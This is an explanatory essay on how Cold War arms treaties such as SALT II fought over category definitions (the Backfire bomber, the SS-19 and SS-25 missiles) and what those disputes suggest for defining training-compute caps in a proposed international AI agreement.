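# Disputes over Whether Weapons Fell Inside Arms Treaty Categories, and What They Teach about Compute Caps

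## How treaties and compute caps define what they limit

Arms control treaties limit classes of weapon, such as long-range missile launchers or heavy bombers, and many set a number that neither side may exceed. To apply that limit, the parties have to agree which weapons belong to the class, and they have often failed to. From the 1970s to the 2010s, the United States argued with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, over whether particular bombers, missiles, drones and launchers fell inside categories they had negotiated.

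A compute cap, which limits the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, would raise the same difficulty. Researchers have proposed such caps because the most capable models have needed very large amounts of computation, on specialised chips that governments could in principle locate and monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a cap, set out article by article.

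The effect of a ceiling depends on what counts toward it. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, limited each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The United States also had 177 former launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of use and partly dismantled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) reproduces a note in which the negotiators excluded these launchers from the count. If the note had included them, the United States would have had room for 177 fewer working weapons under the same ceiling, a little over 7 percent of the total allowed.

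### SALT I and SALT II

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. The first round, SALT I, ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years. Under it, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. A protocol capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

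The Interim Agreement also banned both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, although the two delegations had never agreed what "heavy" meant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) includes a statement that the US delegation made on the day of signing. The delegation regretted that the Soviets would not define the term, and said it would count any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet delegation had not agreed to that definition, and the Americans did not specify how much greater the volume had to be.

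The delegations did agree on a figure for missile silos, limiting growth in their dimensions to 10 to 15 percent, but they did not settle whether a silo could become both wider and deeper. A silo that is 15 percent wider at the same depth holds about 32 percent more, while one that is also 15 percent deeper holds about 52 percent more. In SALT II, the negotiators replaced this wording with a single limit of 32 percent on the increase in internal volume and let each side choose which dimension to enlarge.

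Negotiations on SALT II ran from November 1972 until Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty set a combined ceiling of 2,400 on ICBM launchers, launchers on submarines, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. This ceiling was to fall to 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Lower ceilings applied within the total, including one of 820 for launchers of ICBMs with several separately aimed warheads.

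Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a chronology from NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation. He declared that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes both states as honouring the terms until 1986. That summary is generous, since by January 1984 each government was accusing the other of violations. On 27 May 1986 Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer abide by the limits.

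The two governments' totals still differed four years later, in 1990. The Soviet defence ministry put its own strategic launchers and bombers at 2,484, and the United States put them at 2,580. NTI gives no reason for the gap of 96, which could come from intelligence estimates as easily as from definitions.

### Five ways to draw a category

Negotiators have had five main ways to mark off what they limit.

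- A list of named models: SALT II counted the American B-52 and B-1, among others, as heavy bombers.
- A physical measurement: under SALT II an ICBM was a new type if, for example, its length differed by more than 5 percent from that of the missiles already tested.
- Performance shown in tests: a missile counted as a carrier of multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each go to a separate target, once its type had flown with two or more of them.
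- Inherent capability: SALT II defined ICBM launchers as land-based launchers of ballistic missiles "capable of" a range above 5,500 kilometres.
- A forbidden purpose or act: the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

A list of specific weapons leaves little to argue about at signing, but it omits weapons not yet designed. The SALT II negotiators therefore added a clause for future bombers that could do a heavy bomber's job. A definition based on a measurement covers future weapons too, but it requires an agreed baseline and gives designers a reason to stay just short of the threshold.

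The parties usually worry about capability, which is hard to see from outside. A missile that has never flown 5,500 kilometres may still be able to. Tests give the other side evidence it can observe, but relying on them sometimes produces odd results. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads, so the treaty recorded seven as the maximum for its type, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three. The negotiators had to add a separate American promise to stay at three. A definition based on purpose depends on what the designer intended, so a laser built to measure distances falls outside the words of the blinding-laser ban even if it could blind someone.

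SALT II usually combined methods of defining what it limited. It defined the cruise missile category by capability, a range of more than 600 kilometres, and a flight test beyond that distance established that a missile had it. Once one missile of a type had the capability, every missile of that type counted as having it. In two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the negotiators went further and used location to count every ICBM launcher towards the ceilings on MIRVed missiles.

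### How the parties checked and complained

The parties adopted these devices mostly because of how they could check each other. Under both SALT agreements, they relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors) and had no inspectors on each other's territory. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. A boundary that the sensors could not detect would have been hard to enforce. A state that built or converted launchers after the treaty took effect therefore had to make those for MIRVed missiles look different from those for other missiles.

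When the sensors showed something doubtful, a government could take it to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Its mandate covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each country had its own component, led by a Commissioner, and the two Commissioners took turns as chair under the rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*.

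Robert Buchheim, the US Commissioner, described the Commission's work to senators in a closed hearing, later released as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Both governments had raised questions. On the American side, intelligence agencies first found that something "possibly questionable" had or might have happened, and officials studied the finding before raising it with the Soviets. By September 1979 the Commission was in its sixteenth session. It met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the consent of both Commissioners. Buchheim said this rule made the exchanges fairly candid, though he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

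The Commission also agreed on procedures for dismantling weapons, and SALT II gave it the task of keeping the agreed data on each side's forces. Because it had one component from each state and no one who could rule on a disagreement, it could settle the meaning of a term only if both governments accepted the answer. NTI notes that SALT II had no mechanism for dealing with non-compliance.

### Training, distillation and inference

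An AI model that a compute cap would cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these parameters. The size of a training run is the total number of elementary calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total doesn't depend on speed, so a small group of chips can reach the same number of FLOP as a large one by running for longer.

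Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, a model that starts with no skills learns general patterns from a huge body of text or other data, typically by predicting what comes next. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust its parameters to make attempts like those that scored well more likely.

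Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher might answer a million questions, and the student would then train on the answers. The student can learn much of the teacher's skill with far less computation than the teacher's training took.

Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot replies to a user. A single reply takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. The total can still be very large when a model serves many users or works for a long time on one hard problem, which often improves the answer.

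### The MIRI draft and its thresholds

The draft by Scher and colleagues dates from November 2025. Its four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building an AI far beyond human ability with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such systems by limiting training and research.

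The central definition is broad and counts as a "training run" any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Gradient-based methods, the standard ones, calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. The definition expressly includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Pre-training" is the run that first optimises the parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task. "Post-training" is any training run after pre-training, as well as any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Three thresholds accompany these definitions. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s, data-centre AI chips made by Nvidia, would need to reach the lowest and highest thresholds, and scaling their figures gives the time for the middle one.

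| Threshold | Computation | Rule above the threshold | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Strict, for post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on the post-training run | About 73 days |
| Strict, for training | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on the training run | About 2 years |

Under the draft, developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. That ceiling would have ruled out some models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips can calculate faster at lower numerical precision. So that switching to lower precision would not reduce the count, developers would have to report either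 the operations they actually performed or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

The separate limit on post-training is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had released the parameters publicly. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from running these models but feasible to stop large modifications of them. However, their definition of post-training also covers later training of models that developers create after the agreement begins.

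The main limit in this scheme is a measured amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they use computation as a proxy. The scheme also defines what is allowed in other ways. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and officials may pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. Unauthorised development over the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The coalition's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

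Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for a numerical cap the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty and the limits on warship displacement in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They argue that numbers prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. The silo rule of 1972 supports this only in part, because the parties still had to rewrite it to say what its number measured. The MIRI draft allows faster corrections than SALT II did. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

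Proposals set very different ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a ban above 10^25 FLOP, and proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre for bans above 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI figure. Only the MIRI draft sets a number for post-training, while Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities.

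No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for one does not yet exist. Some laws, including the European Union's rules on modified models, do use training computation as a test.

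## The Backfire bomber and the meaning of "heavy bomber"

The Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, is a Soviet swing-wing bomber that reached operational units in 1974. For the next five years American and Soviet negotiators argued over whether it was a heavy bomber, in which case each one would count toward the SALT II ceiling.

When Brezhnev signed the treaty, his government declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The total was 2,504, so it already had to dismantle 254 weapons to meet the 1981 ceiling of 2,250. American photo-interpreters later counted 131 Backfires built by July 1979. Counting them as heavy bombers would have increased the Soviet cuts by about half.

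### The definition in SALT II

Article II(3), as it stands in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, has four clauses. Heavy bombers were:

- (a) "currently", the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types;
- (b) "in the future", types that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to the aircraft in clause (a);
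- (c) types equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres;
- (d) types equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

None of the four clauses covered the Backfire. It was already flying, but the negotiators had left it off the list in clause (a). Clause (b) begins "in the future", which fits badly with a bomber that had been in service for five years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a critical study from an American conservative think tank, gave the Backfire's two main missiles an operational range of 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres), less than half of what clause (c) required. Neither government declared any bombers under clause (d).

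Clause (b), even if it had applied, set no figure for range, payload or weight. The negotiators left the Standing Consultative Commission to agree on criteria and apply them case by case. The result would have depended heavily on which listed aircraft the Backfire was compared with. One of them, the Myasishchev, known in the West as the Bison, was an old design, and the Heritage Foundation estimated that the Backfire carried about the same payload. Before the treaty, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the Backfire's capabilities were "similar or superior" to those of bombers both sides accepted as heavy.

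The negotiators were stricter about aircraft related to the listed types. A plane of a heavy bomber type could be left out of the count only if it had functionally related observable differences, meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The Backfire was not counted even though it had no such features, and its most obvious relevant feature, a probe for refuelling in flight, suggested long-range missions.

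### How analysts estimated its range

An American satellite photographed the new bomber at its factory in Kazan in August 1969. By the mid-1970s the best satellites could show details smaller than 30 centimetres, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. Analysts measured the bomber's outside dimensions and checked them against planes of known size parked nearby. They used these measurements to estimate the space inside and how much of it could hold fuel. To estimate its range from its fuel capacity, they had to assume how efficient the engines were, how much drag the airframe produced, and how high and fast the crew would fly.

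The usual textbook formula for a jet in steady cruise shows how these assumptions combine:

range = (speed ÷ fuel consumption) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(take-off weight ÷ landing weight)

Fuel consumption here means the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. A 10 percent error in consumption or drag changes the calculated range by roughly 10 percent. An error in fuel load matters somewhat less, because a heavier aircraft also burns more. The Heritage Foundation reprinted estimates from 1975 of 52 tonnes for the empty aircraft, 68 tonnes of fuel and 10 tonnes of weapons. A fact sheet from Tupolev, the manufacturer, gave the fuel load in 1992 as 54 tonnes. If all else is equal and the weapons stay on board, the formula gives about 18 percent more range with 68 tonnes of fuel than with 54.

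In the early 1970s, several organisations estimated that the Backfire had a long range, including the contractors North American Rockwell and General Dynamics, Britain's Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's technical analysts. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they all assumed that fuel filled most of the available volume, that the engines matched an improved version of those on a supersonic airliner, and that the aerodynamics were as good as they could be.

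The CIA then obtained new intelligence, which may have included radio data from test flights, and commissioned further work from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. By April 1975 other agencies knew of the CIA's new analysis, which gave a much lower estimate of the bomber's range. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, disputed the result through 1976. He argued, for instance, that the larger wing of the main production model must have extended its range. CIA analysts replied by citing an unpublished NASA study that found the larger wing's extra drag cancelled the benefit.

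Two writers at the magazine *Flight International* used published dimensions and a grainy photograph to reach an answer similar to the CIA's. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel, and that tanks stretching forward to the cockpit would have put too much weight ahead of the aircraft's balance point. They estimated 50 tonnes of fuel, within 8 percent of the manufacturer's later figure.

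Each camp suspected the other of distorting the evidence. Press reports in 1976 alleged that the CIA had lowered its estimate to help the administration get a treaty. Bill Sweetman, one of the *Flight International* writers, later recounted a McDonnell Douglas engineer's claim that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract to make its team change its figures. That story is second-hand, and the company did not change its figures.

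A National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976 recorded the disagreement without resolving it. The table compares the American figures with the Soviet claim and the range that became known after the Cold War. The Soviets gave a radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, which is at most half its range. The table doubles or halves each figure to make them comparable.

| Estimate | Range, one way | Radius, out and back |
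|---|---|---|
| Soviet claim, January 1976 | 4,400–4,800 km | 2,200–2,400 km |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 6,530–7,690 km | 3,260–3,840 km |
| US Air Force, 1976 | 10,000 km | 5,000 km |
| Known after the Cold War | 6,800 km | 3,400 km |

The true range lay near the bottom of the CIA's bracket, and the Air Force had overestimated it by nearly half. The Soviet claim was well short of the truth if it described a flight at high altitude and economical speed, but it could have been accurate for a mission with a low-level or supersonic stretch, which burns fuel much faster. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, asked in Moscow which flight profile the number assumed and what the range would be at high altitude and subsonic speed. According to his *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, a Soviet general replied by repeating the "maximum operational"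 radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres.

### One-way missions and refuelling

Knowing the Backfire's true range would not have settled whether it was a heavy bomber. SALT II's 5,500-kilometre threshold for ICBMs was the shortest distance between the north-western Soviet border and the north-eastern border of the continental United States. A bomber with a range of 6,800 kilometres could cross that distance but not fly back. Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of Defense under President Gerald Ford, argued that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States on one-way missions, with the crews landing in third countries. The CIA and the State Department called this sort of capability "marginal" in the 1976 estimate, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force called it "significant".

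Refuelling in flight would have extended the Backfire's range, whichever estimate of that range was right. Every Backfire seen up to 1976 had a refuelling probe, and staging through Arctic bases could have shortened the distance to American targets. But the Soviet Union had few tankers, so the CIA and the State Department thought intercontinental missions unlikely. They expected the Soviets to build tankers or upgrade the aircraft first if they ever planned such missions in numbers. Military intelligence officials replied that Moscow could use the bomber's existing range whenever it chose. A Navy officer working on the dispute wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

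The CIA and the Air Force were partly answering different questions. The CIA judged the Backfire by the missions the Soviets had based and equipped it for, chiefly strikes around the edges of Eurasia and attacks on ships. The Air Force considered what the aircraft could do in the worst case. A definition that used the phrase "the mission of a heavy bomber" could support either approach, because nobody had specified whether that mission included a return flight.

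### Bargaining over a separate limit

The United States also had a reason not to press for a definition based on reach. Since 1969 the Soviets had wanted to define as strategic any weapon that could strike the other side's homeland. That definition would have included American aircraft based in Europe and Asia, which Washington was determined to keep out of the talks. The United States also had a medium bomber, the FB-111, which it did not count.

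*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a 1979–80 study by Croker, an American Air Force colonel, traces how the American position changed. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the ceiling of 2,400 in a statement that did not mention bombers. Kissinger told reporters afterwards that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 would count as heavy. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of arms control, immediately objected and wanted about 50 Backfires included in the Soviet total. Kissinger then allowed the American delegation to raise the issue of the Backfire in Geneva. In early 1975 the Soviets proposed a draft treaty that left out the Backfire, and the Americans proposed one that included it. By May the arguments in the working group on definitions had become so bitter that the chief American delegate ordered his team to stop trying to define "heavy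 bomber".

From then on Washington looked mainly for a limit outside the definition. Rumsfeld (1976), in *SALT Options Paper*, set out the choices for Ford:

- One option would have put the Backfire off to later talks, perhaps with production held at its current rate in the meantime.
- Another would have left its numbers free but banned upgrades, dedicated tankers, long-range missiles, and basing or training for strategic missions. The paper warned that it would be hard to defend counting the old Bison while the new Backfire went free.
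- A third added a separate cap of 300 to those restrictions. On the paper's reckoning this raised the Soviet ceiling to 2,700 in effect.
- A fourth counted every Backfire within the 2,400, which the paper called "probably unacceptable to Soviets".
- The last let the aircraft go in exchange for a freeze on the largest Soviet missiles.

Kissinger took two proposals to Brezhnev later that month. The first, as Croker describes it, would have exempted the 120 Backfires already built and counted all later ones. When the Soviets refused, Kissinger suggested a separate agreement under which the Soviet Union would deploy no more than 275 Backfires through 1982 and the United States would put cruise missiles on no more than 25 surface ships. He also proposed cutting the main ceiling from 2,400 to 2,300.

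To justify the pairing, Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet figure for the Backfire, 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres, was close to the 2,500-kilometre limit he was offering for cruise missiles on ships. But the Backfire figure was a radius, which assumes a return flight, while the missile limit was a one-way range. Even by the Soviet figure, the bomber could fly nearly twice as far one way as the missile. The argument was still useful in the negotiations because it let him pair the two weapons without deciding whether either was strategic.

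Brezhnev did not reject the offer outright, but he and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated that the Backfire was not strategic. The Soviet ambassador to Washington told Kissinger that the Politburo would never agree to count it, because Soviet leaders had approved it as an aircraft for peripheral attack. Pentagon officials also had doubts about the offer. A revised American plan, with a three-year package and a freeze on production, also failed.

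The American objective narrowed under Carter. The official position in March 1977 was still that the Backfire was comparable to the Bison and should count, but Carter's first proposal that month would have left it out if the Soviets accepted measures to restrict its range. His defense secretary, Harold Brown, cared far more about protecting American cruise missile programmes than about the Backfire. In September 1977 Gromyko suggested a letter of assurances, and the two governments spent most of the next two years negotiating its contents. The Americans asked for a constant rate of production, no basing near the United States and limits on training. Gromyko rejected parts of this request, and in October 1978 the Soviets also declined to confirm their current production rate.

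### Brezhnev's statement of 16 June 1979

At the Vienna summit, Brezhnev handed Carter a short written statement that called the Tu-22M a "medium-range bomber" and said the Soviet Union did not intend to make it capable of operating at intercontinental distances. The Soviets promised not to increase its radius of action enough to let it strike American territory, and said they did not intend to give it that ability in any other way, including in-flight refuelling. They also promised not to raise production above "the present rate".

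The text gave no number for range or production. When Carter asked whether the current production rate was 30 a year, Gromyko would not answer. The next day Carter protested that he had thought the matter was settled before the summit. Brezhnev then confirmed aloud that the rate would not exceed 30. Carter replied that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the treaty.

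The Soviet statement on the Backfire was not part of the treaty, and Brezhnev had not signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *SALT II Treaty in the Senate* (1980) examined it as an "unsigned" Soviet statement with an "oral" American response. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance signed the American record of the exchange. State Department lawyers held that the statement bound the Soviet Union, but the two governments disagreed about what it covered. Carter said in Vienna that any significant improvement in the aircraft's range or payload would breach it, and the Soviets answered that American interpretations did not bind them.

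The promise not to give the Backfire the ability to reach the United States had a more basic weakness, because every American agency believed that it could already do so on some kind of mission. If they were right, the promise had no clear baseline. The statement also left out most of the verifiable restrictions that Washington had sought, such as those on basing and training. On refuelling, the Soviets said only that they did not intend to use it to extend the aircraft's reach, and the text did not mention the probes.

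### Counting 30 aircraft a year

The production promise was easier to check once it included a figure of 30 aircraft a year. By 1983 some American officials suspected that the Soviets were building more than that, and photo-interpreters reviewed earlier satellite images. The CIA's *Backfire Production From 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) describes their method and results. The interpreters used images taken between 15 June and 15 July of each year, when pictures were clearest, and counted aircraft at the factory, the test centres and the airfields.

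| Year to mid-July | Backfires built |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 31 |
| 1979 | 22 |
| 1980 | 30 |
| 1981 | 31 |
| 1982 | 31 |
| 1983 | 30 |

In the four years after the statement, the Soviets built 122 aircraft, an average of 30.5 a year. The analysts were highly confident that the Soviets had built at least 30 every year, and did not believe they had built more than 31 in any year.

The excess over Brezhnev's spoken figure was two aircraft in four years. The choice of cut-off date could explain it, since a bomber finished in late July belongs to a different year from one finished early in the month. The count also left out airframes built for structural tests and one fuselage whose model the analysts could not identify, so true output may have been slightly higher.

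The written promise would have given a very different result. In the year to July 1979, which covers the summit, the factory built only 22 aircraft. The analysts thought it had probably slowed down to retool for a new model. If "the present rate" meant that year's output, production rose by more than a third immediately afterwards. Because Carter insisted on hearing a number in Vienna, the two governments avoided that argument, but the number he obtained also allowed the Soviets to build more aircraft than they had in the latest year.

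### The case in the Senate

The Senate took up the Backfire in 1979, before anyone could test the production pledge. Croker found that the bomber drew more attention than its military importance deserved. It was one of the few issues in a very technical treaty that senators could easily explain to voters.

The Armed Services Committee's draft report called the Soviet assurance false because the Soviets were promising to withhold capabilities that the Backfire already had. It argued that they could deploy nearly 400 Backfires before the treaty expired, many of them improved, and that the United States had little air defence left. Making the statement legally binding would only mislead the public, the report argued, because the problem was its content. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee added that a promise about how the aircraft would operate in peacetime was irrelevant to a war.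 The panel estimated that about 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 percent to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver.

The administration relied on how the Soviets used the Backfire. They had assigned it to units for regional and naval attack, and American officials were confident they would detect any training with tankers. In a nuclear war the bomber would arrive after thousands of missile warheads and, as Brown's staff put it, could only make the rubble bounce. Officials also argued that Moscow would have had to scrap another weapon for every Backfire it counted, so it would either refuse or demand that American aircraft in Europe count too. The United States had obtained a limit on Backfire production and remained free to build an equivalent bomber.

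The administration had better evidence about the aircraft's likely role, and the range figures that emerged later strengthened it. But the critics were right that the assurance on range constrained very little. Their complaint also showed how much the exclusion depended on a bargain. If both sides had applied the words "similar or superior" to the Backfire and the old Bison, they could easily have classed the Backfire as a heavy bomber.

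In its November 1979 report, the Foreign Relations Committee tried to give Brezhnev's statements legal force by making ratification conditional on explicit Soviet agreement that they were binding. It added an understanding that a significant upgrade of the Backfire's range or payload would justify American withdrawal. The committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one. Counting by fractions would have recognized that the Backfire was partly strategic, but the Soviets were expected to refuse it.

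Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, worried about small excesses and asked whether building 31 or 32 Backfires in a year would be grounds for abandoning it. Croker summarises the State Department's position as holding firm at 30 and abrogating the treaty if the Soviets exceeded that number. The 1983 count would have tested that position over a single aircraft. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the committee's condition never took effect.

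### The declaration alongside START I

The negotiators of START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic weapons, again dealt with the aircraft in a side document. On 31 July 1991, the Soviet side delivered a declaration "Concerning the Tu-22M Medium Bomber" in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the declaration as the result of a political compromise. Its title kept the Soviet classification that Brezhnev had used twelve years earlier. That day the two governments also exchanged declarations on sea-launched cruise missiles, the weapon that Kissinger had tried to trade against the Backfire in 1976.

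## The SS-25 missile and the rule against new types

SALT II's rules on land-based missiles included numerical limits, though its definition of a heavy bomber did not. The limits followed a dispute in the 1970s over a Soviet missile called the SS-19. They did not prevent another dispute in the 1980s, over the SS-25, because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about the weight of the older missile that Moscow compared it with.

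### The SS-19 and the word "heavy"

SALT I banned converting light ICBM launchers into heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy." It refused because the Soviet Union planned to replace its light SS-11 with the larger SS-19 and wanted to deploy the new missile as a light one, according to *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), an analysis by John Pike and Jonathan Rich in the F.A.S. Public Interest Report. The SS-19 was heavy under the definition that the American delegation had announced on its own.

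Soviet flight tests of the SS-19 began in early 1973. According to Humphrey's *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980), American intelligence could not estimate the missile's size and throw-weight confidently enough to question Moscow until early 1975. The Soviets insisted that the missile was light, and Washington accepted the answer. Humphrey, a senator who opposed SALT II, called the deployment an "obvious circumvention". It did defeat what the Americans had wanted from the rule, but it broke no term that both sides had agreed to.

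In November 1975, American notes attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The final treaty defined an ICBM as heavy if either its launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM already deployed. That was the SS-19, so the disputed missile became the upper limit of the light class. Humphrey objected that the two governments had no agreed figures for the SS-19's weights, which left the United States to rely on its own estimate of the boundary.

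### The 5 percent test

SALT II also tried to slow the introduction of better missiles. Article IV(9), in the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, prohibited both sides from testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except that each could introduce one new type of light ICBM. A missile was a new type if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

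- the number of stages;
- the propellant of any stage, liquid or solid;
- the length, by more than 5 percent;
- the largest diameter, by more than 5 percent;
- the launch-weight, by more than 5 percent;
- the throw-weight, by more than 5 percent.

The rule covered decreases as well as increases. The treaty made an exception for a missile that carried fewer warheads or decoys than its type had carried in tests, because removing them could by itself cut the weight by more than 5 percent.

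Further rules stopped a state from turning its one new type into several. Every missile of that type had to have the same stages and propellants as the first one launched. The other four measurements could change only until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came earlier. Over the last twelve launches of that period, no measurement could vary by more than 10 percent between any two launches. After that period, each measurement had to stay within 5 percent of its value at the period's final launch.

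The exception for one new type was a compromise. The Carter administration first proposed a complete ban on new types, then sought an exception for its planned MX missile, which would carry several warheads. The Soviets wanted to limit the exception to single-warhead missiles. They later said they could accept a complete ban, but by then the Americans no longer wanted one. The two sides agreed to allow one new type of light missile, with one warhead or several.

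The Carter administration had also sought a strict ban on modifying existing missiles, including their guidance systems and reentry vehicles. It gave this up partly because the Pentagon planned modifications of its own. Satellites and other remote sensors would also have struggled to detect a change smaller than 5 percent. The 5 percent threshold was therefore based more on what the sensors could measure than on how much change would matter militarily. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, later described the restriction on new types as only "a gesture" toward limits on quality, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

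The rule did not specify which old missile a modernised one had to resemble, so a state could choose any type it had tested before May 1979, however old or unsuccessful. The Americans got the Soviets to promise not to produce, test or deploy one existing missile, the SS-16. They did not seek the same promise about the SS-13, which few people were thinking about by then.

### Two missiles from Plesetsk

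In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, at the Plesetsk range. It told the United States that this was its one permitted new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile from the same range, the SS-25, which had a single warhead and could travel on a truck. When the Americans asked, the Soviets replied that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13.

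Soviet engineers had first tested the SS-13 in 1965. Problems with its guidance and motors delayed its development, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60. The claim that the SS-25 descended from it had some basis, since both missiles had three stages and solid fuel. American officials at first said privately that the SS-25 differed substantially in both dimensions and throw-weight, but publicly they came to rely on throw-weight, which the State Department gave as the reason for rejecting the Soviet claim.

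The American accusation became firmer as the tests went on. In March 1983, after officials from several agencies had reviewed the evidence, Reagan said it was "difficult to establish" that the Soviets had violated a treaty. In January 1984 his administration called the SS-25 a probable violation. By December 1985 it had dropped the word "probable". The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests. Because the United States had never ratified SALT II, the administration accused Moscow of violating a political commitment to observe the rule.

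By then the missile was in service. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed its deployment in October 1985 and called it an "unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). A Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that there had been no deployment "that could be considered a breach of SALT II" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*).

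### The throw-weight figures

For more than two years the public heard only that the difference exceeded 5 percent. Gertz (1985) then reported in *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will* that the administration believed the SS-13 had only half the throw-weight of the SS-25. In 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 percent more than the SS-13's. These figures conflict, because Gertz's would make the SS-25's throw-weight 100 percent more than the SS-13's. Gertz or his sources may have been speaking loosely, or the estimate may have changed.

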